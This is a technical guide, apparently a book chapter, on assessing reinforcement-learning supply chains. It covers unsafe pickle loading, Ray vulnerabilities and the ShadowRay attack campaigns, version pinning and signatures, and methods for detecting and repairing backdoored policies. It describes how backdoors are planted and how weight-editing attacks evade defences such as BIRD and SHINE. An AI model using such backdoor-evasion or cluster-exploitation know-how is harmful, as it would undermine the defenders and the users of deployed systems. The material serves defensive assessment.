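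PyTorch's ordinary .pth files use pickle. The function that loads them has a setting that restricts it to weights and a few simple data types, which blocks most hostile files. The setting's default has changed between PyTorch versions, and any library that calls the function can turn the protection off, so an assessor should check how the pipeline's code calls it.

Stable-Baselines3, a popular reinforcement-learning library, saves a policy as a .zip archive. The archive contains the weights as PyTorch files and, separately, the settings and other objects, some of which are pickled. If only the weights were protected, an attacker could still use the pickled objects.

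A dataset can also carry hostile code. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57516* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a flaw in Ray, software that spreads computing jobs over many machines. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.) One of Ray's functions for reading datasets opened any pickled file it found in an archive, and loaded PyTorch files with the protective setting turned off. Any hostile code in those files would run on every machine that processed the archive. If the delivery robot's makers bought recorded drives from another warehouse in such an archive, they could lose control of their cluster before anyone had checked the rewards in the data.

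*CVE-2026-57516* (2026), a record in OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, confirms that version 2.56.0 of Ray fixed the flaw. The flaw's severity is 8.6 out of 10. An attacker can exploit it only if somebody loads the archive, but the function is meant for loading archives from outside.

### Ray and its missing password

Ray is relevant to reinforcement learning because RLlib, a widely used library of learning algorithms, runs on it. Ray's best-known weakness is that for years it had no login of its own. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) describes how a remote attacker can run any code by submitting a job, just as legitimate users do. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and marks it as disputed.

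Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputes that this is a flaw. It regards the design as deliberate, because Ray exists to run the code that people send to it and isn't intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. *Security*, a page of Ray's official documentation, warns that anyone who can reach the ports of the dashboard or the job service can run code on the cluster. Ray doesn't isolate jobs from each other or limit what individual developers can do, so the people who run the cluster have to provide any isolation themselves.

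In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported a campaign, which it named ShadowRay, against exposed Ray clusters. According to The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*, Oligo found thousands of compromised servers, some of which attackers had controlled for at least seven months. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the graphics processors and obtained database passwords and access tokens for payment and messaging accounts. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* attributed the problem to misconfigured clusters and offered a tool for finding open ports.

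*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their software on every machine in a cluster. They kept processor use to about 60% to avoid attention. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory were in use. The paper reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. That count includes some decoys that researchers run to attract attackers, and it does not show how many servers were compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz also work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks.

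The attackers in both campaigns wanted money and computing power, and neither The Record nor Lumelsky and Elbaz describe anyone altering a policy. The attackers could have altered one, though, because an exposed Ray cluster gives anyone the access that SleeperNets requires.

### An attack from inside the controlled network

A later vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593, made Anyscale's position harder to defend because it let attackers reach Ray inside a controlled network through a developer's web browser. If a developer running Ray visited a malicious website or saw a malicious advertisement in Firefox or Safari, a script on the page could submit a job to Ray on the developer's own computer or to a cluster elsewhere on the company's internal network.

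OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), a copy of the official advisory, explains why Ray's protection failed. Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking a label that scripts in Firefox and Safari can change. The attacker also needed *DNS rebinding*, which makes a browser treat an internal machine as part of the attacker's website. A firewall that blocks outside connections wouldn't stop this, because the request comes from a computer inside the network.

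INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) rates the flaw as critical, at 9.4, and gives Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, as the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities nearly nine months later, on 17 August 2026. It gave federal agencies three days to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI*. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) links to CISA's listing. The security company Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) reports that the operators of the RondoDox botnet had begun using the flaw within days of its disclosure, so a team that waited for CISA's listing before updating would have been exposed for months.

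Version 2.52.0 also introduced Ray's first built-in authentication. Until then, anyone with network access to the dashboard could interact with the cluster, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged on Anyscale's behalf in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. The new system requires a *token*, a secret string that every machine and user of the cluster shares. It was off by default at first. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters.

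| Vulnerability | How the attacker gets in | Severity | Fixed in | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 | Submits a job to a cluster within reach | 9.8 (on an older scale) | No direct fix; optional tokens from 2.52.0 | Both ShadowRay campaigns |
| CVE-2025-62593 | Uses a developer's browser | 9.4 | 2.52.0 | Listed by CISA in August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-57516 | Supplies a hostile dataset | 8.6 | 2.56.0 | None mentioned by INCIBE or OSV |

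A team that moved to 2.52.0 in response to CISA's listing would have blocked the browser attack but remained vulnerable to the hostile dataset. Its cluster would also have had no authentication unless somebody had turned on the tokens. The assessor therefore needs to know how the cluster is set up, as well as the version number in the inventory.

### Pinning versions and checking hashes

The first check is that everybody is assessing the same files. *Pinning* means fixing the exact version of every package, including the packages' own dependencies. Storing a hash for each package also lets the installer reject a different file with the same name and version. With a stored hash of the genuine torchtriton package, an installer would have rejected the malicious replacement.

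Downloaded policies need the same checks. The delivery robot's makers downloaded their starting policy by name, which leaves them open to AIJacking. If a publisher changes its account name and a stranger can take over the old one, an unchanged download script may fetch the stranger's file. Comparing the file with a stored hash would reveal the switch at the next download. For the first download, the team needs a hash from somewhere other than the download page, such as the publisher's own website.

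A pinned package doesn't receive security fixes. In August 2026, a team that had pinned Ray 2.51 to keep its experiments reproducible would have been running a version with a flaw that attackers were exploiting. Each pin should have an owner and a review date, and a severe vulnerability should prompt an immediate review. After an update, the team records the new hashes and repeats the tests that depended on the old version.

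### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the signature matches the file. The team has to get the public key from a source it trusts, because an attacker can sign a file with their own private key and publish the file alongside their public key. If the file isn't signed, the inventory should record that, along with any evidence the team has of its origin.

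A valid signature proves that someone with the publisher's key signed this exact file, but it isn't evidence of how the policy behaves. Verification would succeed if the uploader of the starting policy had edited its weights, as InfrectroRL does, and then signed the result. It would also succeed if the publisher had unknowingly introduced a backdoor by training the policy with a poisoned buffer, such as TrojanentRL's. If someone steals the key, a valid signature no longer proves that the file came from the publisher.

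Signatures are still worth checking because they narrow down who could have tampered with a file. A valid signature rules out people who could only alter the file on its way to the team, leaving the publisher, anyone who could use its key, and anyone who could tamper with the policy before the publisher signed it. An assessment report should list "signature verified" under origin, not behaviour.

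### Loading weights without running code

Teams can avoid unsafe deserialization by using a format such as safetensors, which stores only arrays of numbers with their names and sizes. They build the network from their own reviewed code, then load the numbers from the file. A malicious file could still contain bad values, or the wrong number of them, but it contains no code to run.

Many older policies exist only as pickled files. If developers need one, they should open it on a temporary machine with no stored passwords, no network connection and no access to other projects, export the weights as plain numbers, and delete the machine. Only the exported numbers should go to the training cluster. This protects the computers, but a backdoor in the weights would pass through the conversion unchanged.

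The same rule should apply to everything that arrives as a saved object: datasets, replay buffers, normalization statistics and checkpoints from interrupted training runs. The Ray flaw in reading datasets shows that these need as much care as programs, but engineers tend to think of them as data and be less careful with them. Searching the code for every place that loads a saved object will usually produce a list short enough to review by hand. The search should include the libraries, since in Ray's case the dangerous call was in the library, not the user's own code.

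### Scanning dependencies

A dependency scanner compares installed package versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. It is quick enough to run every day, and it should be run on the training environment itself because a list of intended packages may be out of date. Field Effect notes that ordinary software inventories often miss Ray because AI teams install it as a Python package, frequently inside containers (sealed bundles of software and settings) that nobody manages like a normal computer. Scanning the container images and searching the network for Ray's services would find copies that the team had forgotten.

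A clean scan result is only as reliable as the database behind it. The OSV record for Ray's missing authentication lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, although later versions also lacked authentication until Ray added tokens. A scanner that relied on this record would miss the flaw in a cluster running version 2.9, however exposed the cluster was. According to The Record, some databases left the flaw out because of the dispute. A scanner set to ignore disputed entries would also miss it.

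Scanners also look only for problems that somebody has already reported, so they miss newly malicious packages. A team may therefore prefer to wait a few days before adopting a routine release, to give others time to find problems. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait, as the RondoDox attacks show. The simplest rule is to decide from the release notes, delaying new features but not fixes for flaws that anyone can exploit remotely.

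### Isolating the cluster

Isolating a Ray cluster matters more than which version it runs. The cluster should sit on a private network closed to the internet, and developers should reach the dashboard through an encrypted, authenticated connection. Ray's documentation recommends separate clusters for jobs that must be kept apart. Training on a stranger's simulator and training the production policy would be good candidates for separation, because code in one job could otherwise read or alter the other.

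Tokens add a layer of protection but don't replace the private network. According to Ray's documentation, they never expire, Ray stores them unencrypted by default, and an eavesdropper can read them on an unencrypted connection. Even in version 2.59, starting a cluster's main machine by hand without a token triggers only a warning, and the cluster runs unprotected. The assessor should therefore try to submit a harmless job without a token and confirm that the cluster refuses it.

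This test is worth repeating from the internet, an ordinary office computer and a machine in another project. Anyscale's port-checking tool covers part of the work, but it can wrongly report that no ports are open if a firewall redirects traffic from one port to another. It also can't show whether an open port would accept commands from a stranger, whereas trying to submit a job can.

Outgoing connections need limits too. In the second ShadowRay campaign, compromised machines fetched new instructions from a public code-hosting site every 15 minutes. Limiting the training cluster to a short list of addresses would have blocked these requests, as long as the hosting site wasn't on the list. Passwords and access keys on the cluster should give access to as few other systems as possible.

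The team should also compare Ray's figures with independent measurements, such as those from the GPU drivers or the cloud bill. Ray's dashboard showed processors as idle on one cluster where they were in use, so a team that watched only the dashboard would have missed the theft. If the team finds an intruder, it should remove the malware and treat every policy trained on the cluster after the break-in as suspect, since whoever could run a mining program could also have changed the rewards or the weights.

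### Comparing weights with the publisher's original

Matching hashes prove that a downloaded file is identical to the publisher's original, so the team doesn't need to compare the weights. Comparing them is useful when the hashes differ for a reason that may be innocent, such as somebody converting the policy to another format, changing its description or training it a little further. The team can then load both sets of weights without running any code from the files, match up the layers and subtract one set from the other.

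If only the format has changed, all the differences should be zero, apart from rounding if the conversion reduced the precision. Further training usually changes nearly every weight by a small amount, whereas an edit like InfrectroRL's should change only a small share of them. Suppose the robot's first layer connects 100 inputs to 64 neurons, which makes 6,400 weights. Taking over one neuron changes at most 100 of them, or 1.6%, and sets most of those to exactly zero. These changes, along with one or two altered neurons in each later layer, would stand out against thousands of unchanged weights.

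Vyas and colleagues don't test this check, and some attacks could evade it. An attacker who trained the policy further after the edit would hide the pattern among thousands of small changes. The post-training injection that Ma and colleagues study uses further training rather than a direct edit, so its changes would look much like those of a legitimate update. In either case, the team can conclude only that the file differs from the original, and has to ask whoever changed it for the training records or go back to the original.

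The comparison also requires a trustworthy original. If the publisher's first release already contained the backdoor, both files would have it and the differences would all be zero. The team can still search a single file for neurons that respond only to a small patch of the image, but a clean network may have legitimate uses for such neurons. This search is less informative in convolutional networks, because every neuron in the first layer takes input from only a small patch.

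## Testing a trained policy for hidden backdoors

A team with no trustworthy original to compare weights with has to look for a backdoor in the policy itself. Guessing triggers is impractical because there are too many possibilities. Suppose the delivery robot's camera image measures 84 by 84 pixels and the trigger is a 3 by 3 square. If each of the nine pixels is either black or white, there are 512 patterns and 6,724 places to put them, which makes about 3.4 million possible triggers. With 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10²¹ patterns for a single position.

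Some methods narrow this search, and others look for signs of a backdoor without finding its trigger. The methods a team can use depend mostly on what it has access to besides the policy.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The policy file and a set of reference policies | A suspicion score |
| BIRD | The policy, its value network and a clean environment | A probable trigger, a verdict and a repaired policy |
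| PolicyCleanse | The policy in a form that runs, its environment and its rewards | Opponent moves that make it fail, and a repaired policy |
| SHINE | The policy and an environment where the trigger appears | A probable trigger and a repaired policy, but no verdict |
| Subspace projection | The policy and trusted clean states | Filtered observations |
| Activation analysis | The values inside the network and trusted clean states | A warning while the policy runs |
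| BehaviorGuard | The policy's action probabilities and trusted clean runs | A warning and replacement actions |

A *value network* is a second network that estimates the expected return from each state. PPO trains one alongside the policy, but the robot doesn't need it to drive, so a publisher may leave it out.

### Working from the policy file alone

The broadest evidence on testing trained models comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams from universities and companies wrote backdoor detectors, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard of the results. The programme covered models for images, text and reinforcement learning, and later large language models.

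*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is quick, and works best on small models for which the tester has a reference set. In large models, the traces of a backdoor disappear among the other weights. Trigger inversion uses the model to reconstruct an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing time, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

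These conclusions come from results pooled across every kind of model, so they are only indirect evidence about policies. Many policies are small enough for weight analysis, but the delivery robot's makers would need a reference set of warehouse policies, some clean and some with backdoors, and would probably have to train them all. They probably couldn't reuse a detector built for another type of AI, because methods that worked on one type in TrojAI often failed on another until the teams reworked them. A buyer can also estimate loss sharpness from a finished policy, but there is no dependable threshold for it yet.

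Acharya and colleagues, several of whom worked on TrojAI, developed a detector specifically for reinforcement learning. It looks for discrepancies in how a policy evaluates its observations. Vyas and colleagues see some theoretical promise in the detector but consider it impractical because of how much training it requires on the TrojAI benchmarks.

### Reconstructing a trigger with BIRD

Most early attacks teach a policy that triggered states pay unusually well, and the value network learns the same lesson. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, use this to find the trigger. They search for a change $\Delta$ to the observations that makes the value network expect as much reward as possible. In simplified form, the search maximizes

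$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta))\big]-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{size}(\Delta)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{roughness}(\Delta)$$

where $Q$ is the expected return according to the value network. The two penalties favour small, solid patches, because existing attacks used such patches and because meaningless solutions tend to be large or scattered.

The search also returns a pattern for a clean policy, so the tester still has to find out whether the pattern does any harm. The tester adds it to every observation in the clean environment and calculates

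$$\phi=\frac{\bar R_\Delta-\bar R}{R_{\max}}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average return without the pattern, $\bar R_\Delta$ is the average with it, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest difference in return that the task allows. A policy counts as backdoored if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower.

Suppose the delivery robot normally averages a return of 6 per episode, and its best and worst returns are 60 apart. If a pattern makes it crash every time, its average return falls to −50 and $\phi$ is −56/60 = −0.93, so the test flags the policy. If an imperfect reconstruction of the pattern causes a crash only half the time, the average is −22 and $\phi$ is −0.47, so the policy passes. A policy with a backdoor that makes the robot stand still for 20 steps would also pass, even with a perfect reconstruction.

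To repair a flagged policy, the tester resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the pattern. The tester then retrains the policy with the pattern present and the rewards untampered, while keeping its ordinary behaviour close to the original.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on ten policies for each of nine scenarios, five with a backdoor and five without. They report the F1 score, which is

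$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

for $TP$ backdoored policies found, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed backdoors. In Q*bert the score was 0.909, which with five policies of each kind means that the detector found all five backdoors and raised one false alarm. In one of the cooperative games it was a perfect 1.0. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, the score was 0.667. A tester who simply flagged all ten policies would get the same 0.667.

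Ten policies are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A detector that clears all five clean policies could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The evidence for repair is stronger. The table shows average scores with no trigger and with the trigger in every state. "Fine-tuning" means further training in a clean environment, and "subspace" means a filter that needs only clean states.

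| Game | Trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | Subspace | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | No | 298 | 317 | 142 | 320 |
| Breakout | Yes | 8 | 10.6 | 140 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | No | 610 | 614 | 238 | 529 |
| Space Invaders | Yes | 19 | 21 | 325 | 543 |
| Q*bert | No | 13,488 | 13,151 | 4,941 | 13,389 |
| Q*bert | Yes | 150 | 173 | 6,180 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | No | 1,719 | 1,785 | 932 | 1,741 |
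| Seaquest | Yes | 146 | 159 | 853 | 1,686 |

Fine-tuning did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. If the trigger never appears during fine-tuning, there is no training signal to change how the policy responds to it. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded policy for its own warehouse therefore shouldn't expect this to remove a backdoor.

These results are from 2023, and newer attacks undermine the assumption behind BIRD. In the earlier Daze example, the robot's expected return is 5 without the coloured square and 3.5 with it, so a search for patterns that raise the expected return would be unlikely to find that square.

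### Explaining failures with SHINE

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where somebody is already activating the backdoor and the owner wants to stop it. It doesn't require a clean environment, which a policy's user may be unable to build. For a self-driving car, that would take a simulator of real roads and traffic.

The method first collects recordings of the policy's runs, including runs that went badly. A model trained on these recordings estimates which steps contributed most to the final result. In the bad runs, those are the steps where the trigger probably appeared. To find the part of the observation that caused the action, the method then hides as much of the observation as possible without changing what the policy does. For example, if a robot still drives forward when everything except a coloured square is blacked out, the square is a likely trigger. Finally,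 the method retrains the policy in the same environment, limiting how much its behaviour may change in states that appear clean.

In Space Invaders, SHINE raised the average score of backdoored policies from 108.3 to 832.9 when the trigger kept appearing, and from 685.3 to 835.1 in a clean game. In a race between simulated ants, it raised the winning rate against an opponent that used the trigger from 16.2% to 52.4%. SHINE did little harm to clean policies, though the score in clean Breakout fell slightly, from 27.50 to 26.27. Yuan and colleagues see this as a reason to apply SHINE to any policy without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Because SHINE skips that decision, it has no detection rate.

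There is a proven limit on how much the repair can change ordinary performance, but it depends on the largest change in behaviour in any clean state, while the training objective restricts only the average change. A repaired robot could behave as before almost everywhere but differently at a crossing it rarely encounters, so it needs to go through its ordinary safety tests again.

SHINE's main drawback for a pre-deployment assessment is that the trigger has to appear before the method can work. Yuan and colleagues found that 20 failed runs were enough. Collecting them is quick in Pong, but expensive if each failure is a robot crashing into a shelf. The method is most useful after an incident, or when a team's only simulator may contain the trigger.

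### Filtering and monitoring with clean states

A set of trusted clean states allows a simpler defence, which Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022. It learns the directions in which clean states vary and removes everything else from each observation before the policy receives it. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, a state $s$ becomes

$$\hat s = U U^{\top} s$$

Suppose a robot has one sensor for its speed over the floor and another for the speed of its wheels, and the two always agree in clean data. Clean states then vary only along the line where both readings are equal. Projecting a false state of (0.9, 0.1), fast over the floor with slow wheels, onto that line gives (0.5, 0.5). This removes the disagreement between the readings and any trigger that depended on it.

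The same calculation would erase a real skid. That may be why policies kept only 37% to 54% of their untriggered scores with the subspace filter in the table above. Chen and colleagues suspect that the filter distorts clean states that don't fit the learned pattern. It is designed for patches added to an observation, and the missing tile in Breakout also got past this kind of filter. The filter doesn't reveal whether a policy has a backdoor.

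That failure led Vyas and colleagues to look inside the network. Even a trigger that is inconspicuous on the screen must change the values passing through the network to change the action. In activation analysis, the tester records those values during clean runs and watches for unusual ones when the policy is in use. If a neuron stays between 0 and 0.3 in 10,000 clean steps and then jumps to 4, something unfamiliar has reached it. The method suits InfrectroRL, whose hijacked neurons are inactive until the trigger appears, but Vyas and colleagues report testing that attack only against BIRD and SHINE. They recommend activation analysis as a research direction. It can warn of a backdoor but does not remove it.

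A newer method needs only the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare them at each step with their usual values in clean runs:

$$D_t=\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2+\cdots+z_n^2}{2},\qquad z_k=\frac{p_k-m_k}{d_k}$$

Here $D_t$ is the score at step $t$, $n$ is the number of possible actions, $p_k$ is the probability of action $k$ at that step, and $m_k$ and $d_k$ are the average and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. (The published formula adds a tiny number to $d_k$ to avoid division by zero.) Suppose "forward" averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each of the other three actions averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give a score of 1.5. If a trigger raises the probability of "forward" to 1, the score is 10.5.

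Yu and colleagues found that single-agent policies with a backdoor produced more scattered scores even without the trigger, so the method can also screen a policy before deployment. When scores stay high for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard half the time replaces the policy's action with the most common one at the same step in clean runs, ignoring what the robot can see. This worked in the games tested, but in a warehouse the usual action at step 12 could steer the robot into a person, so stopping would be a safer response to the alarm.

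### Searching for moves that make a policy fail

When the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, the tester has to search for moves rather than reconstruct a patch. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this by training a new opponent that earns reward whenever the policy under test loses reward. The opponent acts for 10 steps against humanoid figures or 40 against ants, then stays still for about 50 while the tester watches, because a backdoored agent may take a while to fall over. During this pause, the tester looks for evidence of a trigger, which is a fall in the humanoid games and an unusually large loss in the ant game.

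The search's outcome depends on the starting positions, so the tester repeats it with different random seeds and flags the policy if any search succeeds. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each combination of game and body type, and classified all of them correctly. This test is the largest of its kind here, but zero false alarms among 50 clean agents is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 5.8%.

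A single search found the trigger with at least 11.6% of the seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a tester needs 25 independent searches for a 95% chance of finding it. In a separate experiment, three searches were enough for every agent, but that may not hold for the weaker backdoors in the main test. A search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours on a 2018 graphics card.

All the backdoored agents used a network with memory, while the clean agents in most of the games used one without. Strange behaviour from an opponent might disrupt a network with memory more, so some of the perfect separation between the two groups may come from the architecture rather than the backdoor. A fairer test would use the same architecture for both groups.

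PolicyCleanse covers only triggers that cause lasting harm. A lapse as short as SCAB's four-step pause might not stand out in a total over 50 steps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows their method can also weaken it, though they expect doing so to make the backdoor less effective. *Plan2Cleanse* has the same goal but uses planning, simulating possible sequences of moves instead of training an opponent.

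### Later tests of the older defences

The 2022 to 2024 results are mainly of historical interest, because the researchers chose attacks that suited the methods of the time. Yu and colleagues report newer results for BIRD, SHINE and the subspace filter, but some of these may be the original papers' results rescaled. In eight comparisons without a trigger, the defence multiplies the policy's score by the same factor as in the original papers, to three decimal places. For instance, BIRD multiplies the Space Invaders score by 0.867 in both, though the starting scores were 610 and 722.2. Separately trained policies are very unlikely to agree this closely eight times, so these figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

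The tests on newer attacks can't come from those papers, which didn't include them. The table shows how much of the lost performance each defence restored:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{R_{\text{defended}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}$$

A value of 1 is a full recovery, and values above 1 mean that the policy ended up better than before.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
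|---|---|---|---|
| Older attacks, average | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
| Rewards kept within a fixed range | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
| Trigger spread over four steps, one agent | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Trigger spread over several steps, cooperating agents | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

The performance of BIRD and SHINE dropped most against the attack with limited rewards, which follows Rathbun and colleagues' work on Q-Incept. BIRD's drop is unsurprising because limited rewards leave a weaker trace in the value network. BehaviorGuard remained effective throughout, but its own developers ran the comparison, and they did not study attackers who deliberately keep their action probabilities normal, leaving them to future research.

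The methods also differ in running time. On Atari games, including 1,000 test episodes, SHINE took 6.75 hours, the subspace filter 2.22 hours, BIRD 1.32 hours and BehaviorGuard 35 minutes. The subspace filter also slowed the policy. The test episodes took 1.29 hours with the filter and 14 minutes without it, so it could be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

### InfrectroRL against BIRD and SHINE

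Vyas and colleagues applied both defences to policies with TrojDRL backdoors and to policies whose weights they had edited with InfrectroRL. The table shows average returns after the defence. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

| Game | Defence | TrojDRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SHINE | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Pong | BIRD | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | SHINE | 330 | 5.0 |
| Breakout | BIRD | 275 | 16.9 |
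| Space Invaders | SHINE | 545 | 190 |
| Space Invaders | BIRD | 548 | 263.5 |

In Pong, both defences restored the TrojDRL policies to nearly perfect play, but the InfrectroRL policies still lost almost every point. Vyas and colleagues conclude that InfrectroRL bypasses the defences entirely, which fits the results for Pong and Breakout. In Space Invaders, however, BIRD may have worked in some cases. A clean policy scores about 600 there, and the attack without any defence should reduce that to roughly 160. With BIRD, the average score was 263.5 and the best was 620.

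The attack's design suggests why BIRD fails. InfrectroRL edits the policy after training, when the value network has already learned from untampered rewards, so the value network contains no information about the trigger that could guide a search. The hijacked neuron also responds only to an almost exact match, so an approximate reconstruction of the trigger would not activate it during the test or the retraining.

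SHINE's failure is harder to explain, because SHINE retrains the policy where the real trigger appears. One possible reason is that the edited policy takes the attacker's action almost every time, so it has almost no chance to learn that another action brings more reward. Vyas and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The comparison covers three Atari games, one weight-editing attack and two defences from 2023 and 2024. It shows that a defence that works against TrojDRL can fail against another backdoor. It provides no evidence about activation analysis, BehaviorGuard, or a warehouse robot whose camera can't reproduce a trigger pixel by pixel.

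TrojAI reached a similar conclusion about removal across all kinds of models. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, because defenders can reduce the threat but can't be certain that nothing remains. If the delivery robot's makers find a backdoor, they should discard the policy if they have a clean way to train a replacement, and repair it only if they don't.

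### What an alarm means

Suppose a company screens 10,000 downloaded policies, of which 1% have a backdoor. Its detector finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean policies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged policies, about 15%, have a backdoor. Clean policies are so common that even a detector with a small error rate produces many false alarms. In the experiments on BIRD and PolicyCleanse, half the policies had backdoors. At that share, with the same error rates, 95% of alarms would be correct. Nobody knows what share of published policies have backdoors, so a team should repeat the calculation with several values.

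The false-alarm rate also depends on how many runs the team tests and how many alarms it requires before flagging a policy. BehaviorGuard sets its threshold so that about 5% of clean runs exceed it. A tester who watches 20 independent runs and treats any alarm as proof of a backdoor would flag about 64% of clean policies.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates, 81 of the 90 backdoored policies and about 25 of the 495 clean ones that failed the first test would also fail the second, so 77% of the policies that failed both would have a backdoor. Two methods that both reconstruct patches will probably make the same mistakes, so it would be better to pair a patch search with a monitor of action probabilities.

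Some false alarms point to real defects. TrojAI's researchers found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, even when nobody has attacked them. If all the shelves in the simulator had yellow tape on the floor in front of them, the robot might stop for any yellow tape. A trigger search could find this weakness, and a visitor could exploit it by putting tape on the floor. The makers should fix the weakness without accusing the publisher of planting it.

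### What a negative result supports

In the same example, 10 of the 9,415 policies that pass have a backdoor. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.11%, provided that the 90% detection rate applies to the backdoors attackers use. If half of the backdoored policies have triggers that the method can't find, and it flags those policies only as often as clean ones, overall detection falls to 47.5% and the probability after a negative result is about 0.56%. If all of them have such triggers, the probability stays at 1% no matter how long the search runs.

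The report should therefore state which triggers the search could have found. For BIRD on the delivery robot, the entry might read, "We searched for small, solid patches in the camera image and found none that lowered the robot's return by at least 90% of its range." This search doesn't cover a force sensor reading of zero, a pallet beside a trolley, a second robot that pauses for four steps, or any trigger that only makes the robot late. For PolicyCleanse, the entry should give the length of the opponent's moves, the length of the pause and the number of random seeds.

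A team can estimate the detection rate by planting harmless backdoors in copies of its own policy and running the same search on them. If the search finds 18 of 20, the team has some basis for estimating a 90% detection rate, but only for backdoors that have similar triggers and were planted in the same way. The InfrectroRL results show why the planting method matters, since a team that had practised only on TrojDRL backdoors in Pong would have overestimated how well BIRD and SHINE work against InfrectroRL.

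## Testing the policy under disturbed observations and hostile opponents

A policy without a backdoor can still fail badly when an attacker disturbs its observations. Once the delivery robot is operating, an attacker can interfere at any point from the camera to the motors, including the scaling code and the network, or send another robot into its path.

### The worst disturbance within a limit

Most research concerns an attacker who can shift each observation slightly but can't change the robot's real position. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) set out the problem formally. The attacker looks for the rule $h$ that gives the policy the lowest expected return:

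$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h(s_t)),\qquad \lVert h(s_t)-s_t\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $h(s_t)$ is the observation the robot receives instead of the true state $s_t$, and the last condition lets the attacker change each number in the observation by at most $\epsilon$. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could always show the robot an empty warehouse. The rewards still depend on the true state, so a robot that sees a clear aisle but hits a shelf receives −50.

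The limit $\epsilon$ should come from the threat model. If the camera has a range of 10 metres and $\epsilon$ applies to the scaled distances, a limit of 0.05 is half a metre, which may be far more than a real attacker could manage. A sticker or a laser pointer changes a few readings a lot and leaves the rest unchanged, so a test with a small limit on every reading wouldn't cover it. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a robustness benchmark, notes that disturbing only some of the features can also change a policy's decisions significantly.

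### Why the worst single step may not make the worst episode

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) is the common attack that needs the least computation. It calculates which direction of change in each reading would most disturb the network's current decision, then moves each reading by $\epsilon$ in that direction. It takes one calculation per step and does not account for effects on later steps.

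Suppose the robot is at a crossing and an attacker can shift its distance readings by 5 cm. This can make the robot stop or turn right instead of left, but can't make it hit anything there. If the robot drives normally afterwards, the expected return is 5 for turning left, 4 for turning right and 3.5 for stopping. An attacker who considers only the current step therefore makes the robot stop. Doing this at every step keeps it at the crossing forever, for a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. However, the right-hand aisle is so narrow that a 5 cm error can cause a crash. An attacker who plans ahead makes the robot turn right and then hit a shelf, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −46.

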